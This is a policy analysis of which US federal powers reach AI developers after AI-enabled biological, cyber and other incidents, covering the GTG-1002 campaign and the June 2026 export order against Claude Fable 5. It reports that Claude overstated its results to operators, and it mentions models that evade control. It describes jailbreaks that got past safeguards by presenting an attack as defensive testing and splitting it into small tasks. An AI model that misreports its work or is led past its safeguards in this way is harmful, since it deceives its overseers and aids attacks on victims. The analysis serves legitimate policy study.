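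A separate White House policy on high-risk biological research, issued in July 2026, applies when scientists plan to create a dangerous agent that came out of computer modelling. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including building the model, unless an entity of concern such as a hostile country takes part. In Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, says the policy will hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable, but does not mention model developers.

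### What these powers could do to the developer

By the fifth month, the government has used most of the powers available to respond to a biological attack, almost all of which are directed at parties other than the AI developer.

| Power | What it governs | Effect on the developer of the attacker's model |
|---|---|---|
| Public health emergency | Federal money, staff and health-care rules | None, though the Secretary could hire it to help study the disease |
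| Quarantine | Infected people and their movements | None |
| Emergency authorisation | Unapproved medicines and tests | None |
| PREP Act | Lawsuits over medicines | Possible immunity if its model helped to design one |
| Stafford Act | Disaster relief | None |
| National Emergencies Act | Whatever the president's chosen statutes cover | None directly, but it can unlock powers over companies |
| Biological-weapons crimes | Attackers and people who knowingly assist them | Charges only if it knew |
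| Military support | Dangerous material and the site | None |
| DNA-order screening | Suppliers and federally funded buyers | None |

None of these powers clearly allows an official to withdraw the model, restrict its customers or inspect it. The main federal tools that could apply to the developer are export controls and the Defense Production Act. Both come from trade and industrial law, and an outbreak does not trigger them automatically.

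Officials could simply ask the developer to act, and after hundreds of deaths the developer would find it hard to refuse. The Inquirer reports that OpenAI had held a series of briefings on biological risk with the White House and half a dozen agencies by August 2026. Those contacts would speed up cooperation and give the developer a chance to explain its own model before anyone else did.

### Getting the developer's records

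The technician's laptop shows that he paid for an account with a frontier developer. The FBI would first send the company a letter requiring it to preserve his data for 90 days, because companies often delete chats that users have erased. The FBI would use a subpoena to get his name and payment details, and a judge's warrant to get the chats.

These rules come from the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 with email and remote data storage in mind. It is not entirely clear whether a chatbot company counts as a provider under the Act. Investigators would probably get a warrant anyway, so that a defence lawyer could not raise the question at trial.

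The Act also lets a provider hand over chats without a warrant if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Disclosure is voluntary, so the developer decides what the FBI sees in an emergency, when time is shortest.

The search is much harder before investigators have a suspect. Agents might ask the company to search every customer's chats for references to the virus, but courts have divided over comparable searches of location data and search-engine records. The company may also notice something before investigators do. In September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported that people had bypassed its biological safeguards. It described them as working scientists and did not claim that they meant harm. Such a report could give the FBI a lead, but the company chooses what to look for.

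A grand jury can subpoena the developer's documents, including test results and emails about whether the model was safe to release. Wasil and colleagues expected a company's employees to be among the first to know about a model's dangerous abilities, and recommended that the government interview them regularly. A subpoena would provide the same knowledge only after the harm had occurred. Grand-jury secrecy also limits whom prosecutors can tell, with exceptions for terrorist threats, so the officials deciding what to do about AI might know less than the prosecutors.

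Investigators might want to ask the model the technician's questions again, perhaps with its safeguards off. They would need the exact version he used and probably help from the company's engineers. It is uncertain whether a court could compel that help. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone.

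### How much help models give

The chats show that the technician asked the model several hundred questions about laboratory work, which looks damning but doesn't prove that he needed the answers.

The best public experiment on this point is by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone through tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was one that laboratories use to carry genes into cells.

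The main measure was how many people finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI access did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. Among people with AI access, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without it, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with access were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

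The trial was too small for its result to be reassuring. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The real rates were far lower, so the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do, and it tested novices rather than trained biologists. The AI models it used are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

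Developers' assessments of newer models are more worrying. These companies set **capability thresholds**, levels at which their internal rules require stronger safeguards. In summer 2025 OpenAI judged that its models were close to "high" capability in biology, which it defines as abilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". As a precaution, it then treated its ChatGPT agent, released that July, as having reached that level, without definitive evidence that it had. In "System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5" (June 2026), Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

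The trial and the system card can both be right, since a model might help a beginner only a little and a well-funded team a great deal. But the trial is also a reason for caution about developers' tests, because models that do well on written biology questions may be much less useful in a laboratory. An outsider would find it hard to check whether a particular assessment overstates or understates the risk.

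The companies also decide how strict the safeguards should be. The Inquirer reports that Anthropic loosened the biological restrictions on its most powerful model in August 2026 after researchers complained that they were too tight. Federal law did not require Anthropic to ask permission for the change.

### When nobody can prove the model mattered

Now suppose the technician dies of his own virus before the FBI finds him. His account with the frontier developer contains forty questions that any biology student might ask. His laptop holds an **open-weight model**, whose parameters anyone can download. He has deleted his chats with it, and no company has a copy. He also has three textbooks and a pile of printed papers on his shelf.

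*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are all making biological capabilities more widely available. A successful attacker may have relied on several of them, which would make it hard to determine how much each contributed.

The trial's pooled estimate is that a model makes success 1.42 times as likely. At that rate, about 100 of every 142 people who succeed with a model would have succeeded without one. The model would have made the difference for the other 42, or roughly 30 percent. That share is 62 percent at the top of the estimate's range and zero at the bottom. The calculation assumes that a determined attacker resembles an undergraduate volunteer and that the model never misleads someone who would otherwise have succeeded. Even on those generous assumptions, the best public evidence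 cannot show that the technician probably needed AI.

The medical response would go ahead whether or not the attacker had used an AI model, because none of its triggers depends on that. If the suspect died and had no accomplices, the criminal case would end without a trial, so nobody would have to examine his chats with the model in court.

California's Senate Bill 53 is one of the few laws under which the model's role would matter. Its clause on models that evade control also covers expert-level help with a biological weapon, if the model contributes materially to harm on the same scale. It excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, so the developer could point to the three textbooks on the technician's shelf and argue that it had nothing to report.

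The developer might still come under suspicion. Its forty saved questions would be the only AI records that the FBI or a congressional committee could read, because the open-weight model, which may have helped far more, would have left no records to subpoena. A developer that keeps thorough logs could therefore lose more standing than one that keeps none, which could discourage companies from keeping the records investigators would need next time.

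## Who leads the federal response to an AI-enabled cyberattack

Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), which President Obama signed in July 2016, settled most questions about who leads the federal response to a cyberattack. It gives each agency a job but puts none in charge of the others. No later president appears to have revoked it, though several of the offices it relies on have closed or changed.

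Under the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), a cyber incident is any event on or through a computer network that endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computers, the information on them, or the equipment they run. Federal agencies then do three jobs at once:

- **Threat response** means pursuing whoever did it. The FBI leads, collecting evidence, identifying the attacker and looking for other victims.
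- **Asset response** means helping the victim. The Department of Homeland Security leads, now through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, whose staff offer technical help and warn others with the same weakness.
- **Intelligence support** means analysing what the incident reveals about wider threats. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) leads.

An official message reproduced in Government Technology compares a cyber incident to arson and the asset responders to firefighters. A private victim handles a fourth job itself, which includes dealing with customers, lawyers and the press. The government usually stays out of that work.

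The definition doesn't require an attacker, so it would cover a model that escaped and damaged a hospital's network, and it might cover a bad software update. The FBI leads threat response because a foreign state could often be behind a serious incident. The same three agencies would start work before anyone knew the cause, so the directive gives only weak support to the idea that an incident's cause determines which agency leads.

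A **significant cyber incident** is one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, public confidence, or public health and safety. White House committees can order the agencies to form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group for such an incident, or any two of the main agencies can request one. The group is mandatory only when the incident affects companies that Homeland Security has listed because an attack on them could cause a regional or national catastrophe. Each agency in the group keeps control of its own people, so the FBI cannot give orders to CISA.

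### What has changed since 2016

The Cyber Response Group, a committee above the agencies, sets policy. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) named as its chair the president's Cybersecurity Coordinator, "or an equivalent successor". The first Trump administration abolished that post in 2018, and Congress later created a National Cyber Director with a larger office. The director, Sean Cairncross, announced his departure in November 2026. Geller (2026), in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*, reports that he had clashed with other officials over AI security.

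Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is filling in, according to *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (Arcand, 2026). The president has nominated Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as the permanent replacement. The White House also plans to move its cyber teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council but gave no completion date, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*.

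PPD-41 assigned the intelligence role to ODNI's Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, but ODNI said in August 2025 that it would close the centre. ODNI argued that National Intelligence Council staff already monitored the same material. Officials who spoke to Defense One (2025) called the centre critical for sharing cyber information across the US government and with other governments.

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which turns the directive into procedures, also dates from 2016. CISA released a draft update for comment in December 2024 but does not appear to have published a final version. A March 2025 executive order called for a review of all critical infrastructure policies. Wiley Connect's *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts* lists several older emergency directives that officials had to reconsider, so more of the structure may change.

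#### Reporting rules

Once CISA's rule takes effect, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in 16 sectors to tell CISA about a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed a legal deadline of October 2025. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* reports that CISA also missed its own target of September 2026, and that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations.

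The final CIRCIA rule reached the White House for review on 1 October. It was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino (2026) in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. It is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*.

#### Staffing

CISA has shrunk faster than any other part of the federal response. Roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, left in the first months of President Trump's second term. *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (IBTimes UK) reports, citing a memo, that virtually all of its senior officials had left. In August 2026, Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office to study the damage (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*).

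The administration is hiring at CISA again. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reports that the agency has added more than 200 people and expects to add more than 400 others in the coming months. But the president's fiscal 2027 budget request would cut $385 million and about 867 positions from the agency, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. If Congress passed the request unchanged, CISA would lose more positions than the hiring drive is meant to fill.

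### A gang locks up an electricity utility

Suppose that one Monday morning in January 2027, control-room staff at an Ohio utility serving 350,000 homes find their screens locked. A criminal gang demands $9 million to unlock them. Over the previous three weeks, one of its members used a commercial AI model to write convincing emails to employees, search stolen files for passwords and plan a route from the office network to the control room. Crews can still work the switches by hand, but 60,000 homes have no power.

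The utility probably first calls its lawyers and the private security firm it keeps on retainer. It then has to tell the government, although the 2022 law's reporting rule is not yet in force. Mandatory reliability standards require large grid operators to notify CISA and the electricity industry's information-sharing centre within an hour of deciding that a serious compromise of their control systems is reportable. The utility also files an emergency report with the Department of Energy. Mascellino reports that only federal civilian agencies must currently report incidents to CISA, which is true of most of the economy but not of these operators.

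No one is required to report a cyberattack to the FBI, though most utilities would. The first agency to learn of an attack must quickly alert the others, so the FBI would soon know either way.

By noon, agents from the nearest field office want to copy the infected machines before anyone wipes them, while the security firm, advised by CISA, wants to wipe them and restore power. Responders have to balance investigation against recovery, but PPD-41 has no rule for resolving such a disagreement. The utility owns the machines, so its managers have the most influence over the decision.

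The Department of Energy joins as the **sector agency**, the department responsible for knowing a particular industry and its companies. (Congress now calls these sector risk management agencies.) Treasury would have this role for a bank, and the Environmental Protection Agency for a waterworks. Energy officials work out which substations matter most and how long crews can run them by hand. If the utility is not on Homeland Security's list, Energy and the FBI can still get a coordination group by jointly requesting one. Because homes are without power, that group would combine with whichever body is managing the blackout.

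The Energy Secretary also has an emergency power that the other agencies in the group lack. Under the Federal Power Act, once the president declares a grid security emergency in writing, the Secretary can order grid operators to take protective steps for up to 15 days at a time. When the danger comes through computer networks, the law requires "a malicious act", so the power would cover a gang's attack but not a failure caused by a faulty forecasting model. Lawyers could dispute whether it covers a model that acted on its own. The orders would apply to companies that run or use the grid, but not to the company that sold the gang access to its model.

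#### When anyone calls the developer

On Monday nobody knows that an AI model was involved. Phishing emails don't show who or what wrote them, and the malware may be an ordinary tool that criminals have used for years. CISA's new reporting form would not necessarily reveal the AI's involvement either. It has questions about malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insiders, but Mascellino's account of the changes mentions none about AI.

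On Thursday the security firm finds a script that the gang left on a server. The script contains the key to an account with a frontier developer, which gives investigators their first reason to contact that company. The FBI asks the developer to preserve the account's data and then seeks a warrant, as it would in a biological case. If the gang had deleted the script, the FBI might have contacted the developer months later, after an arrest, or never.

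The developer's monitoring might also have flagged the account in the second week, when the gang began asking about control-room software. The developer would then have known about the attack before the utility did, but no federal law would have required it to warn anyone. California's Senate Bill 53 covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but only above its threshold for catastrophic harm. Here a gang member chose every target, and the damage is well below that threshold.

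CIRCIA would not close this gap, because only the utility would have an incident to report. The rule may cover large AI companies, since information technology is one of its 16 sectors, but it applies to incidents that jeopardise information or systems without lawful authority. The gang opened an account with the developer and used it without breaking into its systems.

### The campaign that Anthropic reported itself

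There has already been something like an early warning of such an attack. On 13 November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which described a group it called GTG-1002. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It had detected suspicious activity in mid-September and spent about ten days investigating, during which it banned accounts, notified the affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

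According to Anthropic, the group used Claude Code, its programming agent, against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. The operators built a system that broke the attack into small tasks, and they told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security company. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion.

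According to the report, Claude often overstated its results, claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work or presenting public information as secret, so the operators had to check what it told them. This finding counts against the more alarming reading of the attack. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which first gave the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second. The corrected text refers to thousands of requests, often several per second.

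No outside body publicly verified the campaign when Anthropic disclosed it. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish the technical traces, such as server addresses and file signatures, that other security teams use to confirm an attack and look for it on their own networks. China denied involvement. Outsiders could not check the 80 to 90 percent figure because it is unclear what the percentage refers to. If it counts commands, the model's share would be high even if people made all the difficult choices.

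Security specialists said much the same in the following days. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed to the missing technical traces and the attackers' reliance on well-known tools that existing defences should catch. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that hackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people to win rules that would crush open-source competitors.

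LeCun's charge is about motive and would not make the report false. Anthropic also had reasons to keep quiet about spies using its product successfully, and it may have withheld details to protect victims or an investigation. The report's broad claim that agents can do many stages of an intrusion looks more plausible a year later. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source platform built around a language model. According to *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026), the FBI said that the platform automates several phases of an intrusion, from reconnaissance to data theft, and that hackers had used it against numerous organisations since August. But this doesn't confirm who GTG-1002 was or how much of its work Claude did.

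The government's visible response came mainly from Congress. The House Homeland Security Committee invited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, and Logan Graham, who led the company's team for testing dangerous capabilities, appeared at a hearing on 17 December. No federal agency published its own account of the campaign in the weeks after the disclosure, and any work by the FBI or the intelligence agencies was not made public.

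Anthropic had done, at least in public, most of what PPD-41 assigns to the government. It identified the attacker, found and warned other victims, and disrupted the operation by closing the accounts. It also decided what the public would learn. Although its product had just helped spies break into other organisations, the company appeared before Congress as an expert witness, which fits the prediction that developers gain standing after a misuse attack. That standing did not protect it for long, since the government issued the export-control order against it seven months later.

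### The empty seat

PPD-41 describes relations between federal agencies and an "affected entity", the organisation whose computers the incident has harmed. In the Ohio attack, the affected entity is the utility and the gang members are the suspects. The AI developer is neither an affected entity nor a suspect, because nobody attacked its systems and the federal computer-crime statute punishes people who act knowingly or intentionally. But the developer may hold a record of everything the gang asked for, including the names of the next targets, and it can cut off the gang's access in seconds.

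Federal responders also generally defer to the victim about notifying other companies and the public, and they try to coordinate any statement they need to make with the victim. They owe the developer no similar courtesy, though they are supposed to safeguard sensitive business information. The developer could learn from an FBI press conference that officials have named its model.

A coordination group may include private companies when the facts require it, so officials could invite the developer, but they wouldn't have to, and the developer could decline. No federal agency is assigned to AI as a sector, though Homeland Security is responsible for information technology in general. CISA, which is part of Homeland Security, could therefore claim the role of working with the developer if it had enough staff.

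The gap matters most when the agencies want different things from the developer. On Thursday afternoon, CISA would probably want the gang's account closed, since a second utility might be hours from a blackout. The FBI might want it left open for two days so that agents could watch the gang and trace its payments. ODNI might want it open for longer if the gang seemed to be working for a foreign government. PPD-41 requires the agencies to coordinate, but it gives none of them authority to make the developer close the account or keep it open. The company's security staff would have to choose, perhaps without knowing which agency's request mattered more.

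For years, criminals have rented cloud servers, registered web addresses and sent phishing messages through ordinary email services. The technology companies that provide these services are neither victims nor suspects, and investigators deal with them through warrants, informal contacts and occasional joint operations to shut down criminal networks. An AI developer may not need a special arrangement if these methods work well enough.

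They may not work as well here because the developer's records can reveal so much. An email provider can show what a gang sent, but a developer might be able to show the whole plan, including the parts the gang abandoned. The developer's own safety decisions are also at issue. A company that took three weeks to notice the account has a reason to describe the gang as unusually clever, and the FBI would depend on the company's own logs and engineers to test that description. No company could fill the developer's role in the investigation if the attackers used an open-source tool such as ARTEX with an open-weight model.

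### What each agency stands to gain

Past attacks give some idea of which agencies benefit. In December 2020 investigators discovered that Russian spies had broken into federal agencies' networks through software made by SolarWinds. Three months later Congress gave CISA an extra $650 million. In May 2021 a criminal gang's attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the main fuel line to the US East Coast. Within weeks the Transportation Security Administration, which also oversees pipeline security, ordered pipeline companies to report incidents to CISA within 12 hours. Congress passed the reporting law in 2022.

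Most of those new duties fell on potential victims. The main exception was a May 2021 order by President Biden that required companies selling software to the government to meet security standards. It was largely a response to the SolarWinds hack, in which spies hid malicious code in the company's own product. An AI developer whose customer misused a working model could argue that it had not made the same kind of mistake.

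| Body | Position in December 2026 | Probable gain after a serious AI-enabled attack |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Leads the pursuit; needs developers' logs | More agents and closer contact with developers, but no authority over their models |
| CISA | Rebuilding after losing about a third of its staff; reporting rule pending | The most money, and faster progress on the rule |
| ODNI | Closing its cyber centre; its director chairs the AI task force | Little for the cyber response, potentially a lot for AI policy |
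| Department of Energy | Sector agency with emergency powers over the grid | Stricter security rules for utilities |
| National Cyber Director's office | Temporary leader and a reorganisation under way | A stronger coordinating role, if the reorganisation leaves it one |

CISA has the most to gain because it has lost the most. At his confirmation hearing in November, Michael LoSapio, the president's choice to run the agency, declined to say whether he would ask for a larger budget. A blackout in Ohio would make the proposed cuts very hard to defend. Once the reporting rule takes effect, CISA will also be able to subpoena companies it believes have failed to report. But Congress might blame the blackout on CISA's weakness and give the work to someone else.

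A June 2026 executive order also assigned CISA to lead work to harden infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation*. That could give the agency a regular reason to talk to AI developers. But its influence would still come mostly from helping defenders, and it would have no say over what a developer trains or releases.

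Clayton is best placed to turn a cyberattack into influence over frontier AI. As Director of National Intelligence, he leads one of the three jobs under PPD-41, and he is temporarily the president's senior cyber official. AI laboratories are also supposed to report incidents to the Super Intelligence Force, which he chairs. After the Ohio attack, the developer might therefore hear from him before it heard from CISA, even though PPD-41 gives his office the smallest part in helping the utility.

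## Federal powers that reach the developer itself, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

Unlike the public-health and cyber-response powers, a few federal powers let officials act on the AI developer or its model. Officials can use them to restrict who uses the model, order the company to do work, or cut it off from government customers. The powers come from laws that Congress wrote for trade, war production, sanctions and procurement, and none of these laws requires officials to show that anyone has come to harm.

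### Four powers and their triggers

**Export controls** are the most direct of these powers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Giving such technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a **deemed export** to that person's home country.

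The bureau normally publishes its controls, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public comment. It can send one after finding that the technology might end up with, for example, a foreign military-intelligence service. The bureau had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Courts have limited room to intervene, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies. A challenger has to argue that Commerce exceeded the Act or violated the Constitution.

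The **Defense Production Act** of 1950 lets the president make companies accept government contracts and perform them ahead of other work. The president must first find that this serves the national defence, which Congress defined broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. The Act also lets the government demand information from industry, a power President Biden used in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

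After an AI-enabled attack, officials could use the Act to make a developer's engineers and computing power serve the response before other work. The Act would be a weak basis for stopping a release, since a priority contract compels work and does not forbid it. A company could also object to an order for something it does not sell, such as a version of its model without safeguards. Pentagon officials reportedly threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026, then chose a procurement law instead.

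The **International Emergency Economic Powers Act** of 1977 is the basis for most American sanctions. The president must declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes mainly from abroad, and can then block dealings in which a foreign national has an interest. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, so a ban on serving a model to foreign users is conceivable. But Congress barred the Act's use against "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorise tariffs, so courts may not accept every new use of it.

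A **supply-chain-risk designation** lets an agency keep a supplier's products out of government systems and out of contractors' government work. The Pentagon can issue one under either of two statutes, which define the risk differently. Neither statute stops the supplier from selling to the public.

These triggers fit the three kinds of incident unevenly:

| Power | Misuse attack | Loss-of-control accident | Infrastructure failure |
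|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Good fit if foreign users could do the same | Possible if the model would be dangerous in foreign hands | Poor fit |
| Defense Production Act | Can compel help with the response | Can compel help with the response | Can compel help if the service matters to national defence |
| Emergency economic powers | Good fit only for a threat from abroad | Poor fit unless a foreign state is involved | Poor fit |
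| Supply-chain-risk designation | Weak, because the attacker did the harm | Stronger if the government uses the model | Possible if the supplier's own update caused it |

On paper, then, more of these powers apply to an attack by foreigners than to an accident inside an American company. But almost any model that a company offers online has foreign users, so officials who want to use export controls can usually find a foreign person to justify them.

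### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners doing defensive security work could use it.

Researchers at Amazon then found a **jailbreak**, a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), Amazon's concerns reportedly reached the government through Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing.

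At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including to foreign nationals inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

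#### The legal basis

Commerce cited two grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

The second ground relies on a regulation that concerns a short list of countries, but the order applied equally to a Canadian accountant and a Russian officer. Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses it had in mind.

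A more basic problem is whether using a model counts as exporting it. People who use Fable send questions over the internet and get answers, but they never receive the model's weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau issued opinions that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, and Mayer Brown notes that the opinions are still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

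Commerce's best answer is probably that enough access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because it allows **distillation**, in which a rival asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But Harvard Law Review points out that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a chat window one.

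Rozenshtein offers the government a different argument, that working attack code written by the model might itself be controlled "technology", which the user clearly receives. This argument is better, but it would only support controls on particular answers. To justify cutting off every foreign user, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which removed most of the reason for a court to decide whether access is an export, and no court appears to have decided that.

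#### The jailbreak

The government's version comes mainly from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as reported by Rozenshtein. Sacks said a trusted partner had shown officials a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort.

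Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, does not mention an earlier request. Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence, that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that the flaws were minor and already known. It argued that if withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak became the industry-wide standard, nearly all new releases would stop.

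Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), acknowledges that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing that wasn't already commercially available.

That reply is strong on the particular flaws, though it relies on Anthropic's own tests. It does not fully answer the worry that a technique that gets past the safeguards once might work for something worse. Anthropic now proposes scoring jailbreaks on four measures: how much capability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easily an attacker could use them, and how easily others could find them. The Amazon technique would score very low on added capability. To judge how many tasks it worked for, officials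 in June had three days of evidence about a new model and no agreed scale.

#### How the dispute ended

On 26 June Commerce eased the restrictions by letting selected American organisations use Mythos 5, more than a hundred of them according to Slaughter and May. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

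By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also interrupts more harmless programming requests. According to Anthropic, government testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, which makes the need for the order harder to explain.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. He reserved the right to reimpose controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, and Commerce never conceded that it had lacked the authority to impose them.

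Anthropic therefore regained control over access to its model but gave up some control over inspection. It promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for government tests. Some of these promises extended work it had been doing for nearly two years. The promises also gave it regular contact with the officials who had shut its model down, so its standing with Commerce may have been higher in July than in May.

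### Fear of misuse as a trigger

A demonstration by researchers at a friendly company led to the June 2026 order, the most drastic federal measure yet against a frontier model. No one is known to have used Fable 5 in an attack before the order. Congress responded to the real attack that Anthropic reported in November 2025 by inviting the company to testify.

The model involved in June was more capable than the one in 2025, and officials were more worried. CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons on the day Commerce lifted the controls. Anthropic itself had disclosed the 2025 attack, but in June it was answering an accusation from Amazon.

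The absence of an attacker may matter more than any of these. The argument that developers gain standing after misuse depends on having a criminal to blame. Before an attack there is none, so officials who fear an attack can act only on the company's safeguards. Feared misuse therefore puts a developer in much the same position as an accident would, with inspectors asking why its product is unsafe.

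The episode also suggests that the severity of harm that has already occurred does not alone decide the response. Officials can respond to harm they expect, but then their estimate matters more than the facts, and here the estimate rested on a disputed report.

The nearest-instrument explanation fits the evidence better, because officials used a power that Congress wrote for another purpose and cited legal grounds that poorly matched the case. A third sign would be officials using the same power after a quite different incident, and the obvious case to compare is the breach of Hugging Face the following month.

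### The quarrel with the Pentagon

The June order is harder to interpret because Anthropic was already in a dispute with another part of the government, the Pentagon. Anthropic had held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first company to put frontier models on classified networks. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted that it be allowed "all lawful use".

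On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Hegseth made a formal finding on 3 March, and the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes the two lawsuits that followed.

| | California case | Washington, D.C. case |
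|---|---|---|
| Statute | A military procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Decision | 27 August 2026: Anthropic won | 25 September 2026: Anthropic lost, 2–1 |
| Main reasoning | Enforcing contract limits in good faith is not sabotage | Training a model to refuse tasks can "manipulate" it, whatever the motive |
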